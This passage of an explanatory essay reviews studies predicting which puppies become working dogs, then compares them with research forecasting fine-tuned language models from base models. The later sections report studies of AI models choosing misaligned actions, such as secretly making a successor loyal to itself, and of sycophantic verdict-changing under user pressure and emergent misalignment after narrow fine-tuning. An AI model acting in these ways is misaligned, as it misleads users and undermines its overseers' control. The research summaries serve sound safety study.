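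The temperament traits that predict success also vary by job. Sweden's armed forces test their dogs at 15 to 18 months. Dogs with higher scores for tug-of-war, chasing and interest in fetching were more likely to succeed in training, according to MacLean and Hare's account of a 2012 study by Wilsson and Sinn. At Canine Companions, by contrast, dogs that reacted less to the moving rag were more likely to succeed. The Swedish result agrees with the police studies, in which chasing and fetching were the best-supported parts of the puppy tests. It also suggests that age at testing matters, since Wilsson and Sundgren's test of eight-week-old puppies predicted almost nothing about service work.

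### Puzzles and mothers

Emily Bray had earlier followed a group of prospective guide dogs from birth, and reported the research in a 2017 paper with four colleagues and in her doctoral thesis, *A Longitudinal Study Of Maternal Style, Young Adult Temperament And Cognition* (2018). As young adults, the dogs took temperament tests and problem-solving tasks, including a multistep puzzle. The dogs that later qualified were better at solving problems and less likely to keep repeating an approach that had failed. Dogs that were quicker to bark or whine at a moving stuffed cat were more likely to be released from the program.

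A dog's score on a puzzle may depend partly on its temperament, since a nervous dog might be too worried to try and a calm one might persist. When Bray sorted the tasks into "temperament" and "cognition", the groups fitted the data poorly. A school therefore can't assume that a puzzle measures intelligence. The puzzle could still predict success, even if nobody knows why.

Bray also measured how much attention the dogs' mothers had given them in the first weeks of life. Puppies with less involved mothers were more likely to qualify, even after accounting for the dogs' own test results. A reliable sign that early would be useful because it would be available before any puppy test. But the study included only 21 mothers, and the difference may be due to the genes they passed on rather than their care.

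Other studies have found different effects. Foyer, Wilsson and Jensen filmed 22 German shepherd mothers in the Swedish military breeding programme and tested their offspring at about 18 months (*Levels of maternal care in dogs affect adult offspring temperament*, 2016). NPR's *Coddled Puppies Make Poor Guide Dogs, Study Suggests* (2017) reports that two earlier studies of military and other dogs found the opposite of Bray's result. Wynne, an outside researcher quoted in the article, thinks the effect may be specific to guide dogs.

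Even a single research group has obtained conflicting results on maternal care. *Enhancing the Selection and Performance of Working Dogs* describes the group's study of beagles born in a professional kennel, in which puppies that received more care were calmer and explored more when left alone at two months. In the group's later study of pet dogs born in family homes, puppies that received more care showed more stress and explored less. Until researchers can explain such reversals, a school has no good reason to select puppies by how their mothers behaved.

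### Scanning dogs' brains

A dog that sits still for a stranger may be much more excited than it looks. In *Functional MRI in Awake Dogs Predicts Suitability for Assistance Work*, Berns, Brooks and colleagues (2017) tried to detect this kind of hidden excitement with functional MRI, which tracks changes in brain activity. They worked with dogs that had just started training at Canine Companions. Over two months of short practice sessions, the dogs learned to lie motionless in a noisy scanner. They also learned one hand signal that meant a treat was coming and another that meant no treat.

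In the scanner, each dog saw the signals from its handler and from a stranger. Berns and colleagues measured activity in the caudate (a region involved in expecting rewards), the amygdala (which responds to arousal) and a visual area that responds to faces. Dogs were more likely to be placed if the caudate responded more strongly to the treat signal, and less likely if the amygdala and the face area both responded strongly to the stranger.

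Of the 43 dogs with both scans and outcomes, 33 (77%) were placed and ten were released for behaviour. For comparison, the researchers also predicted outcomes using only each dog's sex and a responsiveness score from 1 to 6, which its trainer gave at about the time of the scan.

| | Brain scan and sex | Trainer's score and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to fail | 12 | 17 |
| Of these, failed | 8 (67%) | 8 (47%) |
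| Predicted to succeed | 31 | 26 |
| Of these, succeeded | 29 (94%) | 24 (92%) |
| Dogs classified correctly | 37 (86%) | 32 (74%) |

The scan had a positive predictive value of 94% and a negative predictive value of 67%. The scan and the trainer's score each identified eight of the ten failures, but the scan wrongly flagged four good dogs, compared with nine for the trainer's score.

That advantage may not hold in new dogs. The table's figures come from the same 43 dogs that the researchers used to build the formulas. When they repeatedly held back a quarter of the dogs for testing, the scan's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.80. They don't report a comparable test of the trainer's score, which had an AUC of 0.85 on the full group. A formula with two variables usually loses less accuracy on new dogs than one with five, so the trainer's score might predict as well as the scan.

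Only ten of the 43 dogs failed and were released, so the scan's true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.62 to nearly 1. The dogs were also unusual, since the researchers had excluded any that reacted badly to recordings of the scanner, and 23% failed when the researchers had expected 60%. Practice at lying calmly in a noisy machine may also have made some dogs better at their job.

Berns and colleagues estimate that scanning all 43 dogs at $2,000 each would cost $86,000, while removing the eight failures early could save $200,000. But the school could have removed the same eight dogs using the trainer's score, without a scanner. Compared with using that score, scanning would have kept the school from wrongly dropping five good dogs, at a cost of about $17,000 each. This might be worth paying if the advantage held up, since raising and training a dog costs more. The researchers suggest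 scanning dogs at 15 months, before formal training starts, but a scan at that age might predict less well.

### Trainers' notes and motion sensors

Recent studies have used machine learning, in which a program derives a prediction rule from past cases. Solomon and colleagues applied it to the 990 dogs at the Israel Guide Dog Center, using the Behavior Checklist scores each dog received when it returned for training. A rule based on these scores, the dog's pedigree and a few other details had an AUC of 0.73 on dogs not used to build it. At best, the program classified 68% of dogs correctly, which was no better than predicting that every dog would fail.

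The researchers then added the comments that trainers had written after the assessment. A large language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots, split the comments into single observations, such as "sometimes fears stairs". It labelled each one as a good, bad or neutral sign and rated its strength. This raised the prediction program's AUC to 0.83 and its accuracy to 76%. At one cut-off, the school could have trained only 55% of its dogs, keeping 90% of those that succeeded and removing 61% of those that didn't.

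This result is much better than the one Canine Companions got from its questionnaire, but the outcome was not independent of the assessment. The school uses the same assessment to choose its breeding dogs, which the researchers counted as successes. The comments also include trainers' overall impressions, so the program may partly have predicted trainers' decisions from their opinions. Solomon and colleagues think the comments mostly contain knowledge that trainers already use. The system could still help a school apply that knowledge more consistently.

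Larger datasets may also improve predictions from questionnaires. Solomon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Amirhosseini and colleagues, who used C-BARQ scores to predict outcomes for two groups of more than 7,500 dogs each. Their best methods were 80% accurate for service dogs and 71% for guide dogs. Without the base rate for the service dogs, we can't judge whether 80% is a real improvement over the 68% that Bray and colleagues obtained from the same questionnaire.

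Sensors could reduce the dependence on human opinion. In the studies that Solomon and colleagues describe, researchers attached motion sensors to dogs' collars and used machine learning to recognise gaits and specific behaviours. In 2020, Mealin and colleagues used the sensor data to predict dogs' Behavior Checklist scores with high accuracy. However, a collar that reproduced the checklist perfectly would predict success only as well as the checklist does. It might still be useful if it saved staff time or made scores from different schools easier to compare.

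### Problem-solving at nine weeks

If some of these abilities are already stable in puppies, a school could measure them before placing a puppy with a raiser. For *Ontogeny and Heritability of Cognitive and Behavioral Traits Linked to Success* (MacLean and Bray, 2019), researchers tested 168 Canine Companions puppies from 65 litters at about nine weeks. *Cognitive characteristics of 8- to 10-week-old assistance dog puppies* describes 14 tasks spread over three days. The sessions lasted about 45 minutes a day, so testing took far longer than an ordinary puppy test. In a pilot study, most of the tasks had been impractical with puppies younger than eight weeks.

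The puppies could already briefly remember where food was hidden and use human gestures to find it. They distinguished sights, sounds and smells about as well as adults, but their memory, self-control and understanding of people were still developing. The researchers tested 160 of them again at about 21 months, after they had grown up in different homes. Dogs that had shown more interest in people as puppies tended to show more as adults, and the same was true of self-control and of following human gestures.

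This is more encouraging than the Vienna study, in which greeting people at six or seven weeks had no relation to greeting them in adulthood. But following a pointing arm had a link of only 0.07 with detection dogs' performance, so even a puppy score that exactly matched the adult score would barely predict how well the dog would search. Interest in people is a more promising predictor for assistance dogs, because graduates looked at people more. MacLean and Bray compared the puppies' scores with their adult scores, not with whether they graduated. The dogs began training in 2018 and 2019, so Canine Companions has the outcomes needed to test whether the puppy scores predict graduation.

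The timing of such a test could also be a problem. Salomons and her colleagues tested more than 100 puppies every two weeks from eight to 20 weeks of age, according to Vet Candy's *Puppy Geniuses?* (2025). The puppies came from organisations including Canine Companions and Guiding Eyes for the Blind. The resulting paper, *Longitudinal evidence for the emergence of multiple intelligences* (2026), reports that skills matured at different rates. On some tasks, puppies performed like adults within weeks of first showing the skill, while on others they did not reach adult level during the study. A low score at eight weeks may therefore mean only that a skill has not appeared yet. Testing again later would help, but repeated testing changed how some skills developed.

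Slightly older puppies may be easier to assess. Science News' *How science can help you train your puppy* describes a Finnish study by Junttila and colleagues, who tested puppies at three to seven months. Impulsiveness, gesture-following and reactions to an unsolvable task were linked to desirable behaviour in adulthood. These traits are similar to those that remained stable at Canine Companions, which makes both results more believable. But most of this age range is later than schools normally test puppies, and a well-behaved adult dog may still not qualify for work.

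### Accuracy, age and cost

The next table ranks the measures by AUC on held-out dogs. The percentage in brackets is the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome.

| Measure | When | Dogs in the study | AUC | Accuracy | Cost per dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist and trainers' notes | Return for training | 990 | 0.83 | 76% (68%) | Staff time |
| Brain scan | Two months into training | 43 | 0.80 | Not given (77%) | About $2,000, plus two months of practice |
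| Checklist without notes | Return for training | 990 | 0.73 | 68% (68%) | Staff time |
| C-BARQ | 12 months | 3,569 | 0.71 | 68% (60%) | 10 to 15 minutes of a volunteer's time |
| In-For-Training test | 18 months | 5,967 | 0.71 | 66% (58%) | About 10 minutes of staff time |
| Reasoning tasks | About 23 months | 121 | 0.52 to 0.61 | 64% to 76% (77%) | Under two hours of staff time |

The C-BARQ is the best value, although three measures have higher AUCs. It costs almost nothing, and it is the only one of the six that a school can use before the dog returns for training. Trainers' notes are the next best value, because schools that already write them would need only the software. But another school should first check the Israeli result against outcomes that the notes did not influence. The reasoning tasks are hard to justify for selecting assistance dogs, since they were the worst predictors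 and take far longer to give than the C-BARQ or the In-For-Training test.

Most of these measures predict success better than the puppy tests, but they also come a year or more later, when the dog is closer to its adult temperament and to the final decision. Researchers have to compare measures on the same dogs to find out whether one is better or merely later. Bray and colleagues did this with the 2,990 dogs that had both a C-BARQ assessment at 12 months and an In-For-Training test at 18 months. The C-BARQ had an AUC of 0.70 and the In-For-Training test had 0.65. The later test, run by professional staff, did not predict better, probably because a raiser has watched the dog for most of a year and the tester sees it for ten minutes.

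The Israeli comparison also suggests that better measurement improves prediction. The checklist scores and the trainers' notes came from the same assessment, so the dogs' age can't explain the rise in AUC from 0.73 to 0.83. Some of the rise may be due to verdicts the trainers included in their notes.

Using the same measure later can still improve predictions. *Prediction of working outcomes in trainee dogs* describes a new test battery for assistance dogs that had an AUC of 0.74 at three weeks and 0.84 at ten weeks, apparently counted from the start of training. The dogs were only seven weeks older, so the gain probably came more from seeing how they responded to training. The South African police dogs' aggression scores similarly became more informative between six and nine months. A school can only get this information by paying for some of the training it hoped to avoid.

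## Can tests of a base language model forecast its fine-tuned versions?

Developers of language models have a forecasting problem similar to a guide dog school's. They build a model in two stages, and after the first they want to predict how it will turn out after the second.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue almost any piece of writing, but it is not yet a reliable assistant. If someone types a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

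The second stage, fine-tuning, trains the existing model further on chosen examples or rewards. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) lists the usual methods. Developers can give the model good answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), reward it for answers that people or other AI programs prefer (reinforcement learning), or train it on pairs of better and worse answers (preference optimisation).

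A fine-tuned model's answers depend on both its pretraining and its fine-tuning, and a test of the base model can measure only the effects of pretraining. Nuti and colleagues compared each layer of a fine-tuned model with the same layer of the base model, and treated the difference between their outputs as the contribution of fine-tuning. When they increased this contribution by 25% in Llama 2 13B, one of Meta's models, its agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%.

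Forecasting what a tuned model can do differs from forecasting how it tends to behave. The same distinction applies to dogs, since most of those Auburn rejected could detect odours well enough for laboratory work.

The model a study starts with also matters. Many papers use "base model" for any model the researchers are about to fine-tune, even one that already follows instructions. Testing such a model is closer to testing an adolescent dog than a puppy.

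### Ability after pretraining

The standard score for a base model is its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss predicts fine-tuned performance well when models differ greatly in size, but much less well when they are the same size, as Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* They built 50 versions of a base model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), varying the data and the training objective, and tried to predict which of two versions would do better after supervised fine-tuning. Perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, was misleading, but other measures taken from pretraining cut the error rate by more than half.

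*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports a case where the ranking of base models reversed after fine-tuning. Weight decay is a training setting that keeps a model's parameters small. Three versions of a one-billion-parameter base model, trained with weight decay of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, had losses of 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706 respectively. After fine-tuning, the two versions with higher losses did noticeably better on reasoning tasks. Lower loss usually went with better final results, but three of the paper's five groups of models included exceptions.

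Longer pretraining can also make a model harder to adapt. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) argues that stopping pretraining earlier can give better results after fine-tuning. A developer who judged progress only by pretraining loss could therefore keep lowering it while making the fine-tuned model worse.

Tests seem to predict better when they more closely resemble an assistant's work, as tests resembling police work sometimes did for police dogs. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test. Researchers wrote pairs of answers to medical, legal, financial and other requests. One answer met every criterion on a list, and the other was about as long but broke some of them. They then measured how often each of 16 true base models picked the better answer. These scores correlated above 0.90 with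 the performance of the models' instruction-tuned versions. Scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, were only weakly related to that performance.

No puppy test has come close to 0.90, but the two kinds of study are not comparable. The 16 models ranged from four billion to a trillion parameters, and such a wide range makes prediction easier. A puppy test would also predict police work very well if it were given to every breed from Chihuahuas to German shepherds. Some of the small models also picked the better answer less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, so part of the 0.90 may reflect whether a model could handle the question format.

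Li and colleagues also trained three of the base models with reinforcement learning on medical questions. After training, the models ranked in the predicted order, which would happen by chance one time in six. One model with four billion parameters had scored higher before training than an older one with seven billion, and it also did better afterward, so the test was measuring more than size.

### A short trial run

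A developer can also start fine-tuning, stop early and forecast the final result. Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) did this with more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs in *TuneAhead*. For each run, they recorded 14 features of the training data, such as how many examples were near-duplicates, and ten features of a 100-step training trial, such as how steadily the loss fell. A prediction rule then used these features to estimate the final MMLU score. The trial took about eight minutes, and a full run roughly three hours.

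On 370 held-out runs, 95.1% of the predictions were within three percentage points of the true score. That share fell to 49% when the predictions used only the data features, and to 56% when they used only the trial.

This is far more accurate than anything in the dog research. But TuneAhead forecasts which training will suit one model, while a puppy test forecasts which puppy will suit one kind of training. Nearly all the runs in TuneAhead's main experiment differed in their data and settings, but the starting model was always Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions.

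The results also show how much a predictive value depends on the base rate. Luo and colleagues tried several pass marks for counting a run as successful. The last column of the next table is calculated from the other figures.

| Pass mark | Runs that reach it | Runs selected by the forecast | Successful runs kept | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.0% | 43.4% | 96% | 97% |
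| 60% | 30.3% | 27.6% | 91% | about 100% |
| 70% | 2.9% | 8.8% | 84% | 28% |

Nearly three in four of the selected runs missed the highest pass mark, 70%, although the prediction rule had not changed. So few runs reached that mark that small prediction errors filled the selection with near misses. The forecast was still almost ten times better than picking runs at random.

A prediction rule built for one model does not automatically work for another, much as the British puppy test did not work in California. The researchers had to build new rules for two other models, using 400 to 450 runs each, and only 73% to 75% of those predictions were within three points. One of these models, Qwen2-0.5B, appears to have been a true base model.

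Three of the same researchers then asked why some results are easier to forecast than others. In *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (Luo, Wang and Tang, 2026), they split the error of the best possible forecast into two parts:

error after c steps = intrinsic limit + remaining training uncertainty

The intrinsic limit is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who had watched the whole run. The rest of the uncertainty shrinks as the trial gets longer. Under certain assumptions about how training settles down, it eventually shrinks no faster than K/c^α, where c is the length of the trial and K and α depend on the task. Making a trial four times as long then removes at most three-quarters of this uncertainty if α is 1, and at most half if α is 0.5. A developer should stop the trial when another step would cost more than the reduction in uncertainty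 is worth.

The researchers repeated the fine-tuning 1,500 times for each task and trial length. When the task was to judge whether a text is positive or negative, the data and the starting model were almost enough to forecast the result. For school mathematics problems, forecasting the result took a much longer trial, because a run could make no visible progress for a long time and then improve. When the training examples had unreliable labels, even a long trial helped little.

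### Behaviour that starts in pretraining

There is less evidence on whether a base model's tendencies survive fine-tuning. The most direct test, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), compared four 6.9-billion-parameter base models trained from scratch. The models differed only in what their pretraining text contained about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

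The researchers asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of questions, such as whether an AI should secretly make its successor loyal to itself. They then gave all four models the same fine-tuning and tested them again. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The final column covers the main set of questions, with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

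| Pretraining text | Base model, main questions | Base model, other questions | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | Above 9% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% | Between 9% and 34% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The best base model was still the best after fine-tuning, but the base model that did worst on the main questions ended up better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to correct later if its pretraining data included more examples of bad behaviour.

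The reversal may be less dramatic than it looks. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the 45% and 51% scores both suggest weak preferences, and the two models did equally badly on the other questions. The researchers could afford only one model of each kind, so luck in pretraining could explain the six-point gap. The difference between 9% and 45% is much harder to explain by luck, so the extreme score was the informative one, as it was in the British puppy test.

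In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tracked a single tendency, sycophancy, in many more models. Sycophancy here means changing an answer to suit the user when the user has given no new evidence. They tested 741 saved stages of 30 models, from early pretraining to the finished version.

Their main test used 240 short accounts of something a person had done. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers inserted a verdict, either "wrong" or "acceptable", as if the model had already given it. The user then disagreed, challenged the answer or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The researchers measured sycophancy by how much more often the model changed the verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

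Most models were already sycophantic before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning typically changed a model's average sycophancy by about 11 percentage points, raising it in some models and lowering it in others. Averages for base models ranged at least from 10 points, in the Swiss model Apertus, to 54 points, in a version of OLMo 3. A base model's average may therefore be a rough guide to the average of its fine-tuned version.

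The base model was a very poor guide to which questions would cause trouble. After accounting for how each model answered without pressure, the researchers measured how much of the remaining prediction error an earlier stage's reactions to pressure could remove. The base models' reactions typically removed 3% of this error, and at most 31%. Reactions measured after supervised fine-tuning removed 39% to 89% in two well-documented families of models, and those measured after preference optimisation removed 78% to 97%.

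Two finished models built from the same base could react differently to disagreement. In the peanut example, disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's version of the same base model. The researchers also tried to predict the 20% of questions on which a larger model, Tülu 3 70B, was most sycophantic. A list made from the model's previous training stage was 90% correct, compared with 50% for a list made from another model with the same base and 20% for a random list.

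The exceptions were five models whose developers had used reinforcement learning directly on the base model, with no supervised fine-tuning first. For these, taking the base models' reactions into account removed 33% to 94% of the remaining error, perhaps because this kind of training preserved more of the original behaviour.

Pretraining and fine-tuning are also not fully distinct. In OLMo 3, sycophancy more than doubled late in pretraining, within 2,000 steps after the developers added text containing instructions. A base model can therefore already have had some training in acting as an assistant.

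### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change behaviour that the developer did not intend to change. Researchers found that training a well-behaved assistant to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether a base model's harmlessness scores predict those of its fine-tuned versions. They took models that already followed instructions and fine-tuned them on narrow sets of bad examples, such as risky financial advice. They then compared each model's harmlessness scores, question by question, with those of its original base model. On the two larger sets of questions, the average correlation was 0.30. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to questions where their base models did too, but the base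 models' scores explained only about 9% of the variation.

That happens to match the average correlation for young dogs in Fratkin and colleagues' meta-analysis, but that correlation is across individual dogs. Zhang and colleagues compared questions put to the same model, so their result can't show which of two base models would produce the safer assistant.

The same researchers also tried to predict the harmlessness scores from each model's internal activity as it read the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning. These predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in the scores. The training data also mattered, since different bad examples led to harmful answers on different questions.

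An experiment with artificial data suggests that pretraining can affect how far such damage spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. After narrow fine-tuning, bad behaviour in other areas rose with that share from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task, but stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest. Tice and colleagues tried to use this kind of link to protect models, but their stories about good AI did not prevent emergent misalignment.

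Harmless-looking data can have side effects too. A model trained on number sequences can pick up a preference for pandas if the program that wrote the sequences had that preference. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict such changes without training the model. They ran the training examples through the untuned model, averaged its internal activity, and added that average to the model's activity while it answered questions about its favourite animal, leader or place. All three starting models were already assistants. The table shows the share of answers in which one of them, Qwen3-14B, named the target.

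| Target | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13% | 26% | 30% |
| The United Kingdom | 5% | 13% | 11% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9% | 22% | 98% |
| New York City | 76% | 83% | 3% |

The method correctly predicted the direction of three of the four changes, but its estimate of the size of the Reagan effect was far off. On a larger model, it predicted 23% for pandas, and the true figure was 63%. Even these results overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the added activity and used the best result in each case. A developer who had not yet trained the model could not tell which result was best.

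The method also failed to rank datasets by risk. All four datasets in a safety test made Qwen3-14B less safe, as predicted. But the dataset predicted to be the most dangerous led to 45% unsafe answers, compared with a prediction of 52%. The most harmful dataset led to 48%, compared with a prediction of 45%.

The New York result shows why such studies need a comparison group. Fine-tuning on neutral data cut that preference from 76% to 1%, so the biased data may have raised it slightly compared with ordinary fine-tuning. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar instability during fine-tuning on neutral data. Preferences that started out stronger fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87, but in no consistent direction, so initial strength helped predict how much a preference would change but not which way. This is partly because a preference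 that starts near zero has little room to move.

Asking a model how it will behave works even less well. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine AI assistants how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. The average correlation between their answers and their real behaviour across situations was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the assistants could read the exact test questions, but asking them about AI assistants in general did just as well (0.28). The average behaviour of other models was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.53.

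The researchers then fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour. Their predictions therefore partly described how they had behaved before the training. A developer who relied on such predictions would have to measure the behaviour again after each round of training.

### How far the comparison with puppies goes

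The comparison with working dogs is an interpretation, since none of these researchers proposes it. It holds best for the effect of later shaping. A base model's reactions to pressure predicted little about the finished assistant, while reactions measured near the end of training predicted a great deal. Similarly, tests of puppies at eight weeks are weak predictors of working success, and tests done once training is under way are better ones.

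Early tests may forecast poorly for different reasons in puppies and language models, because a puppy matures even without training, while a base model changes only when someone trains it. A base model's scores can still be poor forecasts of its fine-tuned versions' scores, so training alone can break the link between early and later scores. This doesn't show that training is what breaks the link in dogs.

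A bigger practical difference is that a base model can be copied. A developer can fine-tune the same model many times and measure how much the results vary, whereas a school can train a puppy only once and never learns whether a released dog was unsuitable or just unlucky. The developer can also fine-tune models with poor scores, while schools that release low-scoring puppies don't find out how those dogs would have done. Often the developer doesn't need a forecast from the base model, because a short trial run takes little compute and is more informative.

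Developers can also read the training data, whereas nobody has a full record of a puppy's year with its raiser. But inspecting the data doesn't always reveal bias. Wang and colleagues checked their biased datasets with keyword searches and another AI model, and neither method found anything wrong.

The assumption that a base model has a temperament is the hardest part of the comparison to defend. A puppy may behave differently with a stranger than with its raiser, but it is one animal with one history, whereas a base model can continue a villain's speech as readily as a nurse's. Tice and colleagues therefore define a base model's starting tendencies only in relation to a particular character, such as an AI assistant. A score from one prompt may be a poor guide to behaviour under another, and fine-tuning partly determines which character the model plays for users.

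Dog researchers have studied hundreds or thousands of individuals, but each dog was trained only once. AI researchers have studied thousands of training runs but few independent base models, and the experiment most like a puppy test used only four. A better experiment would build several dozen small base models from different text, test them all as assistants, and then give each the same fine-tuning several times. Zeng and colleagues built 50 models to study ability, so an experiment of this size is feasible.
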